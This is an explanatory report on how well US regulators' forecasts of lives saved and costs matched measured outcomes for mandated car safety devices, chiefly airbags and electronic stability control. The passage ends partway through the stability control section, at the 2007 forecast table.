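# How Accurate Were Impact Estimates for Mandated Safety Technologies?

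## What is an impact assessment, and how is its accuracy checked?

An impact assessment is a government's official analysis of a rule's expected costs and benefits, made before the rule takes effect. American agencies call it a regulatory impact analysis. When a rule requires carmakers to fit a safety device, the assessment forecasts how many deaths and injuries the device will prevent and how much it will add to the price of a car. Economists call this forecast an ex ante estimate. Years later, when millions of cars have the device, statisticians can estimate from crash records how many people it saved, and engineers can take the parts apart and price them. These measured outcomes, or ex post estimates, are the only way to check the forecast.

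Car safety has a long record of such checks. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began evaluating the devices associated with its own rules in 1975. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that by June 2014 the agency had evaluated virtually every life-saving technology that carmakers introduced between about 1960 and 2010. Charles Kahane ran NHTSA's evaluation division for almost two decades. Governments now write similar forecasts for rules on AI models, but with much less data on past harm.

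### Who writes the assessment

NHTSA issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set requirements for new vehicles. The first took effect on January 1, 1968. Some are meant to prevent crashes, for instance through better brakes, and others to protect people in a crash. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply.

The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. The Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains that the department, the agency's parent, requires an economic analysis for every proposed and final rule, not only the major ones. The agency that wants the rule therefore also writes the forecast. The White House budget office (OMB) provides an outside check through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which OMB describes as leading the government-wide review of regulations. OMB also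 supplies the manual for these analyses, Circular A-4. In February 2025, following an executive order, OMB rescinded the manual's 2023 version and went back to the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts.

### The two formulas

NHTSA's benefit forecasts share one general form, which Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (2023), give as target population times effectiveness times a money value. Written out to show how the device spreads through the vehicles on the road, it becomes:

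Deaths avoided per year = target population × effectiveness × increase in fleet share

Benefit = deaths avoided × value per death avoided

Total cost = unit cost × number of vehicles affected

The target population is the deaths, injuries or crashes that the device could in principle prevent. NHTSA estimates it from crash data, whereas analysts assessing a carcinogen infer the number of deaths from exposure levels. Deaths come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of fatal crashes on American roads, and injuries come from a national sample of police-reported crashes. Analysts then decide which of those crashes the device could have affected, and Aiken and Brumbaugh warn that this involves considerable subjective judgment.

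Effectiveness is the percentage by which the device reduces a given harm among those who have it, compared with a stated alternative. Aiken and Brumbaugh call it the key parameter and typically the hardest to estimate. Before a rule, analysts estimate it from computer simulations, expert panels that read crash reports, and tests with dummies. Analysts may also have statistics from real crashes if some cars already have the device.

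Fleet share is the proportion of all vehicles on the road, not just new ones, that have the device. The forecast should count only the increase in fleet share due to the rule.

The money value is the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million for one death fewer. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. Injuries are valued as fractions of this figure. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since with prices and real incomes. A forecast that used the 2012 figure can therefore look 36 percent too low beside an outcome valued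 at the current one, even if the number of lives is the same, which is a good reason to compare lives rather than dollars.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year would die in crashes of the relevant kind if no car had the device, and that the device prevents 20 percent of those deaths. Without a rule, carmakers would fit it to 30 percent of cars; the rule raises that to 100 percent. Once the old cars have left the road, the rule avoids 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 140 deaths a year, worth about $2.0 billion. If the device costs $100 and makers sell 15 million vehicles a year, the rule adds it to 10.5 million of them at a total cost of $1.05 billion, which is less than the benefit. But if the device turns out to prevent only 10 percent of the deaths, the benefit drops to $994 million, which is less than the cost.

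In the first year, those 10.5 million vehicles make up about 4 percent of a fleet of 250 million, so the rule avoids roughly eight deaths, worth $119 million, while buyers pay the full $1.05 billion. Analysts therefore add up the benefits over the whole life of the vehicles and discount the later ones.

### How statisticians and engineers measure the outcome

To measure a device's effectiveness, NHTSA's statisticians compare the crash records of vehicles built just before and just after a given model received it. The two groups are otherwise nearly the same car, which removes much of the effect of differences in age and design. Stability control and curtain airbags were on sale by 2002, but the agency had to leave them out of its 2004 study because cars equipped with them had not been on the road long enough for this comparison. Where it could, NHTSA repeated the comparison on later vehicles,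 and the effectiveness percentages for the main devices have stayed fairly stable.

NHTSA uses a statistical model to convert percentage reductions in deaths into numbers of lives saved. Kahane explains the model in a short conference paper, using the example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars of 1960 design. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut those deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if worn, would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510. Frontal airbags would then have cut the remaining deaths by 25.3 percent, to 381.

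FARS records only the 381, so the analyst works backward from the actual deaths in modern cars, estimating how many people would have died without the newest device, then without the next newest as well, and so on. Using this method, Kahane estimates that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. In 2012, 21,696 occupants of cars and light trucks died, compared with an estimated 49,214 had there been none of the devices.

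The measured outcome is based on real crashes, but it is also an estimate, because nobody can observe how many lives a technology saved. NHTSA acknowledges on its website that no database could yield an exact count, as Jensen reported for the news outlet FairWarning.

Cost estimates come from teardown studies, which Simons (2024) describes in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*. A contractor takes apart the equipment from a sample of vehicles, weighs each part, identifies its materials, and estimates the labor and tooling needed to make and assemble the parts. NHTSA multiplies the resulting cost by 1.51 to get the cost to the buyer, which includes the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup. To average over all new cars, Simons then multiplies by the share of vehicles that have the device, so a $100 device in half of them adds $50 to the average car. By this method, the average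 2019 passenger car had $2,428 of safety equipment linked to federal safety standards, about 9 percent of its price. The equipment also added 239 pounds, which raises fuel costs.

Where NHTSA has no teardown, Simons uses the agency's own regulatory analyses, for example for the later upgrade of head restraints and the rule against ejection through side windows. The "measured" cost of these rules is therefore the forecast itself, so comparing the two would show perfect agreement without testing the forecast's accuracy.

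### Where comparisons go wrong

Even with good measurements, a forecast and an outcome can differ because they are defined differently. The most common source of confusion is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Carmakers often fit a device before a rule requires it. Costs and benefits that result from the rule are called attributable, and those of equipment that makers would have fitted anyway are called voluntary. No one can observe the baseline, and *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) describes the convention NHTSA uses instead. NHTSA takes the share of cars that had the device in the last model year in production on the September 1 before it published its proposal, and treats that share as voluntary in all later years. If the share was 30 percent then, 50 percent the next year and 100 percent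 the year after, NHTSA attributes 20 and then 70 percentage points to the rule.

The convention is clear, but it assumes that voluntary installation would have stayed at its level on a single day. If makers had gone on to fit the device voluntarily to 60 percent of cars, the rule in the invented example would have avoided 80 deaths a year, not 140. Simons and colleagues point out that some early voluntary equipment may not have met the eventual standard, in which case their estimate of the rule's effect is too low. It is also easy to ignore the difference between voluntary and required installation. In the news release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. In the underlying study, that is the total for all the technologies, and the standards account for 552,174 of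 those deaths, or 64 percent.

If some cars already have the device, the death count used for a forecast leaves out the people it has saved, so the forecast comes out too low. Aiken and Brumbaugh correct for this by dividing the observed deaths by one minus the product of usage and effectiveness. In the invented example, with the device in 30 percent of cars on the road and 20 percent effective, an analyst would find 940 deaths in the records, and 940 ÷ (1 − 0.30 × 0.20) restores the original 1,000. After the rule takes effect, judging the forecast too early can make it look badly wrong. The device might save eight lives in the first year against a forecast of 140 for the full fleet, even though both numbers come from the same correct assumptions.

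An effectiveness figure also depends on the baseline it was measured against. The 25.3 percent for airbags in Kahane's case applies to drivers who wore a belt. If, for the sake of arithmetic, airbags helped unbelted drivers by the same percentage, they would save 222 of the 879 who died without belts, compared with 129 of the 510 who died with them, or 72 percent more lives. In practice, the percentage may also differ between the two groups. This matters because belt use in the United States rose from under 15 percent in 1983 to over 80 percent by 2007, so a forecast and an outcome two decades apart can concern quite different drivers.

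The same arithmetic affects how analysts divide the lives saved among devices. Counting airbags first and belts second credits airbags with 222 lives and belts with 276. Kahane counts belts first, which credits belts with 369 and airbags with 129. The total is 498 either way. Kahane notes that another order would not change his overall total but might divide it differently among the devices, so the lives-saved figure for any single device depends partly on the order chosen.

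### The total for 1968 to 2019

In December 2024 NHTSA published a study by Simons and colleagues that adds up the costs and benefits, over 52 years, of the technologies linked to its standards for cars and light trucks. Comprehensive benefits include the value of avoided losses in quality of life, as well as avoided losses such as medical care, missed work and vehicle damage. Amounts are in billions of 2019 dollars, and the last column divides benefits by costs.

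| | Costs | Comprehensive benefits | Net benefits | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to the standards | 586 (56%) | 10,888 | 10,302 (63%) | $18.60 |
| Voluntary | 464 (44%) | 6,423 | 5,959 (37%) | $13.80 |
| Total | 1,050 | 17,311 | 16,261 | $16.50 |

Benefits exceed costs regardless of the value placed on a statistical life. Counting only economic losses and leaving out quality of life reduces benefits from $17.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion, which is about three and a half times the costs. The advantage of equipment attributed to mandates over voluntarily installed equipment is less certain, because it depends on how the baseline convention separates the two.

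The study by Simons and colleagues provides little evidence about forecast accuracy, though, because it compares measured benefits with costs and does not use the original predictions of lives saved. They also caution that it is not a direct analysis of the cost-effectiveness of any individual standard. A few devices account for most of the total, so it could be large even if some devices saved no one. In 2012, by Kahane's estimate, seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives saved, and much of that gain came when states passed laws that got people to buckle up. A high return also does not require an accurate forecast. If NHTSA predicted $18 of benefits for every dollar of cost and the device then saved a tenth of the lives expected, the rule's benefits would still exceed its costs, while a rule that barely broke even might have had a perfectly accurate forecast.

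## How well did regulators forecast the effects of airbags?

NHTSA greatly overestimated how many lives airbags would save, but its cost forecast was not far off. In 1984 the agency expected airbags in every car to save 4,410 to 8,960 lives a year beyond those that seat belts already saved. The effectiveness and belt use that statisticians measured in the 1990s imply roughly 1,600 to 3,100 for the same cars. NHTSA also knew that an inflating airbag could injure a child, but it judged the danger small and did not subtract anything for it from its estimate.

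An airbag is a fabric cushion in the steering wheel or dashboard. A sensor detects the sudden slowing of a frontal crash and triggers a gas generator, which fills the bag in about a twentieth of a second, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1996). The bag works without any action by the occupant, which was its great attraction in 1983, when only 14 percent of American drivers wore a seat belt.

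### Forecasts from 1974 to 1984

In 1974 NHTSA estimated that airbags in every car would save 12,000 lives a year. Belts already saved about 3,000 a year, so the estimated net gain was 9,000. Transportation Secretary William Coleman also cited a figure of more than 12,000, and the department's later estimates ranged from 6,000 to 9,000.

NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) traces the agency's forecast of 9,000 lives saved. After the energy crisis of 1974 and the 55 mph speed limit, far fewer people died on the roads, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. NHTSA argued that most of the drop was in crashes too violent for an airbag to help, so airbags would be more effective in the remaining crashes. By 1977 it had raised its estimate of airbags' effectiveness without seat belts from 32 to 40 percent, and the forecast stayed at 9,000. The 1984 analysis noted that deaths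 had also fallen on slower roads and among pedestrians, and concluded that the forecast should have come down by some amount.

To get better evidence, Coleman negotiated a trial in January 1977 in which General Motors would build 300,000 airbag cars and Ford 140,000. The manufacturers abandoned it after his successor, Brock Adams, ordered automatic protection in all new cars that June. The department later repealed the order, and in 1983 the Supreme Court made it reconsider. By then, only about 12,000 airbag cars had reached American roads.

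The rule of July 1984 required "automatic" protection, which meant either airbags or belts that close around the occupant without any effort. Carmakers had to fit one or the other to 10 percent of 1987 models, 25 percent of 1988 models, 40 percent of 1989 models and every car after that, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws first. NHTSA therefore made a separate forecast for each option. If every car had airbags, it expected this many fewer deaths a year:

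| Belt use in airbag cars | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wears a belt | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| 12.5% wear a lap belt | 4,410 | 6,670 | 8,960 |
| 12.5% wear a lap and shoulder belt | 4,570 | 6,830 | 9,110 |

The low and high figures come from NHTSA's range for effectiveness, which was 20 to 40 percent for an airbag without a belt. The agency projected 24,560 front-seat deaths for 1990 if belt use stayed at its level then of 12.5 percent, and assumed that 98 percent of airbags would work. The estimates in the first row are lower because they subtract the lives that would be lost if people who wore belts stopped wearing them. Cars ended up with both airbags and lap-and-shoulder belts, so the last row is the fairest to compare with the outcome.

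### How NHTSA arrived at 20 to 40 percent

The only usable crash records came from 10,281 Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs that General Motors sold with airbags in the mid-1970s. Ten front-seat occupants had died in these cars over 84,008 car-years, or 0.119 per thousand car-years. The rate in similar cars without airbags was the same, so the measured effectiveness was zero. With only ten deaths, the margin of error ran from minus 70 to plus 46 percent, and one more or one fewer death would have moved the estimate by ten points. NHTSA set the result aside, except as a reason not to estimate effectiveness much above 40 percent.

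Three NHTSA analysts used detailed records of 12,050 crashes from 1977 to 1979 in which at least one car had to be towed. No one in those records had died in a car with an airbag, so the analysts had to judge which of the dead an airbag would have saved. Susan Partyka sorted the deaths by direction of impact, speed, ejection and damage to the passenger space, and estimated that airbags would have prevented 22.5 to 27.8 percent of them. Kahane reviewed 781 unbelted front-seat deaths and judged that airbags would probably have prevented 192, or 25 percent. He tested his method by using it to estimate the effect of seat belts, and got 51 percent, close to the 40 to 50 percent that crash statistics showed. A. Malliaris lowered the assumed severity of each injury that an airbag might have reduced, recalculated the victim's chance of dying, and estimated that airbags would have prevented 31.5 to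 42 percent of deaths.

Most estimates from outside the agency were lower. In 1973, a General Motors panel of four engineers reviewed 706 deaths and estimated that airbags would have prevented 18 percent of them. Ford calculated 27 percent in 1971, and the crash researcher Donald Huelke and his colleagues estimated 23 to 27 percent in 1979. Renault told NHTSA that the figure could not exceed 20 percent. The midpoint of NHTSA's range, 30 percent, was higher than all of these estimates except Malliaris's.

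Some experts on NHTSA's task force objected that Partyka's method assumed an airbag was 100 percent effective in every crash where it was supposed to work, when even the most promising devices had fallen far short of that in practice. Others on the task force wanted her upper figure raised.

### What the crash records showed

By early 1996 NHTSA had records of 7,933 drivers who had died in cars with airbags. In *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags*, Kahane (1996) used two comparisons that did not require guessing who would have lived. The first compared driver deaths with front-passenger deaths, using the millions of cars that had an airbag only for the driver. If 100 drivers die for every 100 front passengers in cars without airbags, and 89 for every 100 in otherwise similar cars with a driver airbag, the airbag has cut driver deaths by 11 percent. The second compared frontal crashes with side,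 rear and rollover crashes, where he assumed the airbag had little effect. He then averaged the results.

| NHTSA analysis | Driver deaths in airbag cars | Reduction in driver deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 777 | 11% |
| 1994 | 2,069 | 10% |
| 1996 | 7,933 | 11% |

The estimate barely changed as the number of deaths it was based on grew tenfold, and by 1996 its uncertainty range was 7 to 15 percent. For front passengers aged 13 or older, Kahane found a reduction of about 13.5 percent, based on much less data. These percentages cover all crashes. In purely frontal crashes, the reduction for drivers was about 30 percent, but most deaths happen in angled frontal crashes or other kinds of crash, where he found no statistically significant effect.

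The 11 percent is not directly comparable with NHTSA's 1984 range of 20 to 40 percent. The 1984 range compared unbelted people with and without airbags, while the 11 percent covers both belted and unbelted drivers. Counting both groups, the 1984 midpoint of 6,830 lives saved out of 24,560 deaths is a 28 percent reduction, and the low estimate is 19 percent. The measured reduction is well under half the midpoint, and even the top of its margin of error is below NHTSA's low estimate.

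NHTSA's estimates were accurate for belted drivers but overstated the airbag's benefit to unbelted drivers by a factor of more than two. Kahane found that airbags reduced deaths among unbelted drivers by 13 percent, with a margin of 6 to 19, compared with the 30 percent midpoint of NHTSA's 1984 forecast. For belted drivers he found a 9 percent reduction, with a margin of 3 to 15. NHTSA had not published a figure for the airbag's added benefit to belted people, but its other estimates imply the same 9 percent. It estimated that belts alone reduce deaths by 45 percent and belts with an airbag by 50 percent. Of 100 unbelted people who would die, 55 would still die with a belt and 50 with both, so the airbag saves five of the 55.

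That split is uncertain because the margins of error for belted and unbelted drivers overlap. Survivors also tend to tell police they wore a belt when they had not, which distorts comparisons based on reported use. Kahane checked his result by comparing states with high and low belt use. Airbags cut deaths in frontal crashes in both groups, by somewhat more in the states with low use.

NHTSA was nearly right about how often airbags would deploy. It assumed that 0.8 percent of cars would have a deployment each year. In 1996, there were 520,300 deployments among about 74.6 million airbags, or 0.7 percent, according to figures in a book chapter on the website of Science Serving Society, which publishes the work of traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans. NHTSA's error was in estimating how many people an airbag would save once it inflated.

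NHTSA's 1984 timetable projected that airbags would save 28,470 people over the first ten years, but Kahane estimated that they had saved 1,136 by the end of 1995. This gap is not a good test of the forecast, because only a small share of cars on the road had airbags. Carmakers at first met the rule mainly with automatic belts, and airbags reached the majority of new cars only in 1993. NHTSA later projected that airbags would save about 3,200 people a year once every vehicle had them, and it estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017. The shortfall from the 1984 forecast is larger than these numbers suggest, because that forecast covered only cars, while the 2017 figure includes vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles.

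### Redoing the forecast with measured inputs

Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) tested the forecast more formally in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*. They swapped inputs between two models of the same policy, the one from 1984 and a cost-effectiveness model published in 1997. This helps separate errors in a model's formula from errors in its inputs. The 1984 model became invalid when they put in the 1997 values. The 1997 model made airbags look more cost-effective with the 1984 values than with the actual 1997 values, so the original inputs had been too favorable.

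They identified the three most important errors in the 1984 inputs:

- airbag effectiveness was too high
- the baseline rate of deaths and injuries was too high
- belt use was too low

The 1984 forecast's formula can give absurd results with later numbers. Its row for zero belt use subtracts the lives that belts already save, which is a small number when belt use is 12.5 percent. With the 68 percent belt use that NHTSA reported for December 1995 and the measured airbag effectiveness of 13 percent, the formula shows airbags causing about 4,600 additional deaths a year, because it assumes that the two-thirds of people who wear belts would stop.

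Keeping belted and unbelted people apart avoids the problem, and the arithmetic is short. The 1984 analysts projected 24,560 deaths at 12.5 percent belt use. Dividing by 1 − 0.125 × 0.45 gives 26,024, the number who would die if nobody wore a belt. Of these, 87.5 percent are unbelted, which makes 22,771 deaths. The other 12.5 percent wear belts, which save 45 percent of them and leave 1,789 deaths. Airbags then save:

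1984 midpoints: 0.98 × (22,771 × 0.30 + 1,789 × 0.09) ≈ 6,850

Measured effectiveness: 0.98 × (22,771 × 0.13 + 1,789 × 0.09) ≈ 3,060

The first result is close to the 6,830 that NHTSA published. Raising belt use to 68 percent leaves 8,328 deaths among the unbelted and 9,733 among the belted. Belts have already prevented about 6,500 deaths that airbags might otherwise have prevented. For the baseline, the table below uses the 20,400 front-seat deaths that NHTSA counted for 1983 instead of its projection of 24,560. This substitute assumes that deaths would have stayed level if belt use had not changed.

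| Inputs changed from 1984 | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6,850 |
| Baseline deaths only | 5,690 |
| Belt use only | 3,320 |
| Effectiveness only | 3,060 |
| Effectiveness and belt use | 1,920 |
| All three | 1,590 |

The error in effectiveness or the error in belt use alone would have made the forecast about double what it should have been. Their effects don't simply add up, because lower effectiveness for unbelted occupants matters less when fewer occupants are unbelted.

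The bottom two rows are probably too low. They assume that people in potentially fatal crashes wear belts at the same 68 percent rate as everyone on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, told NHTSA in 1984 that people who refuse belts also have the worst crashes. NHTSA answered that it had no data to test this. If the institute was right, there were more unbelted people for airbags to save than the 68 percent rate implies, and the true number would lie between 1,590 and 3,060. Even 3,060 is a third below the lowest estimate in the comparable row of the 1984 forecast.

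The belt-use error is odd because NHTSA forecast belt use quite well elsewhere in the same document. Using the experience of Canadian provinces and 17 other countries, it estimated that belt laws would raise use to between 40 and 70 percent. By 1995, 49 states had these laws and belt use was 68 percent. One table in the document even combined airbags with belt laws. But in its main airbag forecast, NHTSA assumed that belt use would stay at 12.5 percent, on the grounds that there were no data on how airbags would change people's habits.

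The rule probably helped make that assumption wrong. It offered the states a way to avoid automatic restraints by passing belt laws, which no state had in 1983, and Kahane credits it with breaking the "logjam" on those laws. By the formula above, the rise in belt use to 68 percent would prevent about 6,500 deaths a year, several times what airbags add. Even if the real figure is much lower, for the reason the insurers gave, the rule as a whole may have saved more people than its airbags did. No one can know how much of the rise the rule caused, because public attitudes to road safety were changing at the same time.

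### Deaths that airbags caused

An airbag inflates with great force because it must open before the occupant reaches it. Someone already leaning against the dashboard takes that force directly. General Motors stressed this danger in the early 1980s, particularly for small cars, which have less room and need the bag to open faster.

NHTSA discussed the warning at length. Its analysts compared the airbag to a drug with great benefits and "some limited adverse side effects" for some people, in this case children out of their normal seating position. They accepted that a small number of children could be at greater risk from the airbag than from the crash. They relied on a 1980 study by two NHTSA researchers, which found that children would seldom be near the dashboard when an airbag opened, and they expected the number of children at risk to shrink as states required child seats. They concluded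 that the benefits far outweighed the harm, without estimating how many children would die. The chapter *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints* describes this as common in such studies, where analysts mention effects that are hard to value and then put them aside.

By July 1996 NHTSA's crash investigators had identified 22 children apparently killed by passenger airbags in low-severity frontal crashes. Some were unrestrained or badly restrained and had slid forward before the impact. Others were infants in rear-facing seats, which place the baby's head close to the dashboard. The 1984 analysts had expected child seats to reduce the danger, but these seats contributed to it. Fourteen of the deaths occurred before the end of 1995, and over the same years passenger airbags saved an estimated 88 people aged 13 or older, or about six for each child killed. Kahane also found signs that airbags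 did little or nothing for drivers aged 70 and over.

NHTSA's response in November 1996 covered children and what it called at-risk adults, including short drivers who sit close to the wheel. The agency planned to require new warning labels, weaken inflation, allow cut-off switches in vehicles without a back seat, and let dealers disconnect an airbag at the owner's request. In the longer term, it wanted "smart" airbags that would detect who was in the seat. One design used a weight sensor to keep the bag from opening when a child was in front of it. The 1984 analysis had already described a similar switch and estimated its cost at less than $10 per car.

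Carmakers began fitting less forceful airbags in 1998 models, and a 2000 rule required occupant-sensing airbags, which makers phased in over the following years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later counted more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 from frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, nearly 90 percent of them in vehicles from before the 1998 model year. Most of the passengers who died were children. Airbags were saving thousands of lives each year by then, so including these deaths would have changed the totals in the 1984 forecast very little. But an estimate of child deaths would have changed the design, because it would have made the $10 switch look worthwhile.

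### What airbags cost

NHTSA forecast in 1984 that a front-seat airbag system would add $320 to the price of a car and $44 to its lifetime fuel bill because of the extra weight, for a total of $364. The $320 estimate was based on contractors' teardowns of a 1979 Ford system and a 1981 Mercedes system, and assumed a volume of one million a year. Carmakers told the agency to expect about $800, while suppliers said the system could cost less than $200.

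In 1997 John Graham, who later co-wrote the validation study, and his colleagues estimated the cost of dual airbags at $410. To make the figures comparable, the right-hand column below adjusts each forecast for inflation and gives it as a range from 1993 to 1997 prices.

| Source of forecast | Price as stated | Mid-1990s dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coleman's trial, 1977 | $100 | $240–265 |
| Breed, an airbag supplier | $141 | $210–235 |
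| NHTSA, 1984 | $320 | $480–530 |
| Ford | $807 | $1,170–1,300 |
| General Motors | $838 | $1,220–1,350 |
| Graham and colleagues, 1997 | $410 | $410 |

NHTSA's forecast was about 15 to 30 percent too high, and the carmakers' forecasts were about three times too high. The price in Coleman's trial was negotiated for a demonstration, so it may not have been meant to cover the full cost.

Production volume explains part of the carmakers' error. General Motors put the price at $1,116 for 250,000 cars a year and $838 for three million, and NHTSA agreed that airbags would be very expensive in small numbers, perhaps $1,500 per car below 10,000 a year. But General Motors' price at three million cars was still more than twice NHTSA's, because it assumed more expensive parts. It allowed $218 for the passenger airbag, where NHTSA's contractors allowed $85. Ford wanted a military-grade microprocessor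 to monitor the system, because it wanted reliability and feared lawsuits. That chip had cost $35 in 1979, and by 1982 an automotive-grade one cost $4.40. NHTSA assumed that the cheaper chip would be good enough, and the later price of airbags suggests that it was right, or at least that other savings made up the difference.

*The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) found that over three decades carmakers tended to overestimate the future cost of airbags, sometimes on purpose, by assuming small production runs and unusual schedules for recovering their investment. It also found that government and advocacy groups often underestimated the cost. The $100 estimate from 1977 fits that pattern, but the 1984 teardown estimate was if anything a little high. Costs fell steeply once production grew, and the effect on car sales was negligible.

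The forecast did not account for buyers' demand for airbags. In model year 1995, more than 98 percent of new cars had at least one, although the law did not require them in all new cars until September 1997. Carmakers might therefore have fitted some airbags without the 1984 rule, but General Motors had stopped offering them in 1976.

### Were airbags still worth the money?

In *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, Evans (2003) argued that the case for airbags was weak, estimating that the frontal airbags then on American roads had cost their owners $54 billion. He accepted that airbags reduce the risk of death in a crash for both belted and unbelted drivers, but he objected to the price of that reduction and found the effect on injuries still uncertain after millions of deployments. About 1.7 million airbags deployed in 2003, and the owner or an insurer has to replace the airbag after each deployment,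 but only 19,000 of those deployments (about 1 percent) were in fatal crashes.

The doubt about injuries matters because NHTSA had expected airbags alone to prevent between 73,660 and 147,560 moderate to critical injuries a year. By 1996 the agency was reporting that deployments increased the risk of arm injuries. This raises the question of whether the deaths airbags prevent are enough to justify their cost.

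If carmakers sell ten million cars a year and airbags add the forecast $364 to each, the annual cost is $3.64 billion in 1982 dollars. That is about $530,000 per life saved at the forecast 6,830 lives a year, $1.9 million at the 1,920 lives from the recomputed forecast, and $2.3 million at 1,590 lives. Consumer prices have risen about 3.3-fold since then, so in today's money the forecast cost per life was $1.8 million and it turned out to be around $6.3 to $7.6 million. Discounting future lives at 7 percent a year would add roughly 30 percent to each figure. All of these are below the official value of $14.2 million per life, so the benefits of airbags exceed their costs even when only prevented deaths are counted, though by a much smaller margin than regulators had reason to expect in 1984.

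Someone who valued a life at less than about $2 million in 1982 dollars, and didn't count prevented injuries, would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Thompson and colleagues, using a fuller model with real crash data and teardown costs, judged airbags "a reasonable investment in safety". They also noted that critics and defenders of regulation had argued mostly about costs, while the large errors in this case were in the benefits. The regulators' analysis had been biased in favor of the rule, contrary to the common complaint that such studies are biased against safety regulation.

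The case for airbags is weakest on the passenger's side. NHTSA estimated in 1984 that the driver's airbag would account for 4,850 of the 6,670 lives saved, at $232 per car, and that covering the rest of the front seat would save another 1,820 for a further $132. Each life saved on the passenger's side would cost about 50% more than one on the driver's side. This comparison does not subtract the children killed by passenger airbags.

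## Did electronic stability control deliver what was forecast?

Electronic stability control prevents deaths at about the rate NHTSA forecast. In March 2007 the agency expected the system to save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every car and light truck had it. The effectiveness statisticians have since measured implies about 7,100 lives saved a year for the same number of crashes, and perhaps 9,600 if the system also prevents some collisions between vehicles. NHTSA's estimate of how many of those lives its rule would save is much less certain, because it depends on how many vehicles would have had the system without the rule.

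### How the system works

Stability control helps a driver who is about to lose control in a bend or a sudden swerve. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007), the system monitors the car's yaw rate, which is how fast its heading changes. A computer calculates what the yaw rate should be from sensor readings of the car's speed, sideways acceleration and steering wheel angle, and another sensor measures the actual yaw rate.

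If a car in a left-hand bend is turning too quickly, its rear tires are sliding and it is about to spin. Electronic stability control brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the car is turning too slowly, its front tires are sliding and it is heading for the outside of the bend. The system then brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose to the left. Most systems also cut engine power. The driver only has to steer in the intended direction.

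The system cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast will still leave the road. It also does not help a driver who has fallen asleep. It works through the antilock brakes, so a vehicle must have those too.

### Crash records before the mandate

In 1984 NHTSA had evidence from only ten deaths in airbag cars. By 2007 it had years of crash records from cars with stability control, because carmakers were already selling the system. According to Simons, Mercedes-Benz first offered it in 1997, and by 2000 it was standard on most Mercedes and BMW cars. It was in 10 percent of new vehicles in model year 2003 and 29 percent in 2006. In 2005 Congress had ordered the agency to issue a rule by April 2009.

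As usual, NHTSA's statisticians compared vehicle models from just before and just after electronic stability control became standard. As with airbags, they compared crashes the system might prevent with crashes it could hardly affect, such as being hit from behind.

The agency's first study, in 2004, found 30 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 63 percent fewer for sport utility vehicles. An update with more data raised the estimates to 35 percent for cars (margin of error 20 to 51 percent) and 67 percent for light trucks, meaning pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (margin of error 55 to 78 percent). Other studies gave similar results. A University of Michigan study found reductions of 30 percent for cars and 50 percent for sport utility vehicles, and a Japanese study found 50 percent.

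These samples were unrepresentative. The cars were mostly luxury models from Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors, and the light trucks included no pickups. Two carmakers' associations told NHTSA that its estimates might be "overly optimistic", and the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the small samples. The agency replied that its results were statistically significant and agreed with other countries' studies.

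One error, by contrast, probably made the 35 percent estimate for cars too low. Some of the cars had an early version of the system that could brake only the front wheels, and no manufacturer still made that version by 2007. It cut single-car run-off-road crashes of all severities by 32 percent, compared with 46 percent for the version that brakes all four wheels.

The agency also had evidence from a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 simulated emergencies without stability control and in 6 of 180 with it. In a second experiment, on a simulated wet road, stability control reduced losses of control from 38 to 2 percent, but the number of crashes did not differ significantly. Drivers who keep control can still crash, so the simulator results could not have replaced the crash records.

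### The 2007 forecast

NHTSA started with the 27,680 deaths in 2005 crashes that electronic stability control might have prevented, and multiplied that number by the system's effectiveness. Its low and high forecasts differ only in the assumption about light trucks.

| | Deaths in 2005 | Effectiveness (low, high) | Lives saved (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, single-vehicle crashes | 7,717 | 35%, 35% | 2,701, 2,701 |
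| Light trucks, single-vehicle crashes | 7,480 | 35%, 67% | 2,618, 5,012 |
| Collisions with a car at fault | 7,488 | 0%, 0% | 0, 0 |
| Collisions with a light truck at fault | 4,995 | 0%, 38% | 0, 1,898 |
| Total | 27,680 | | 5,319, 9,611 |

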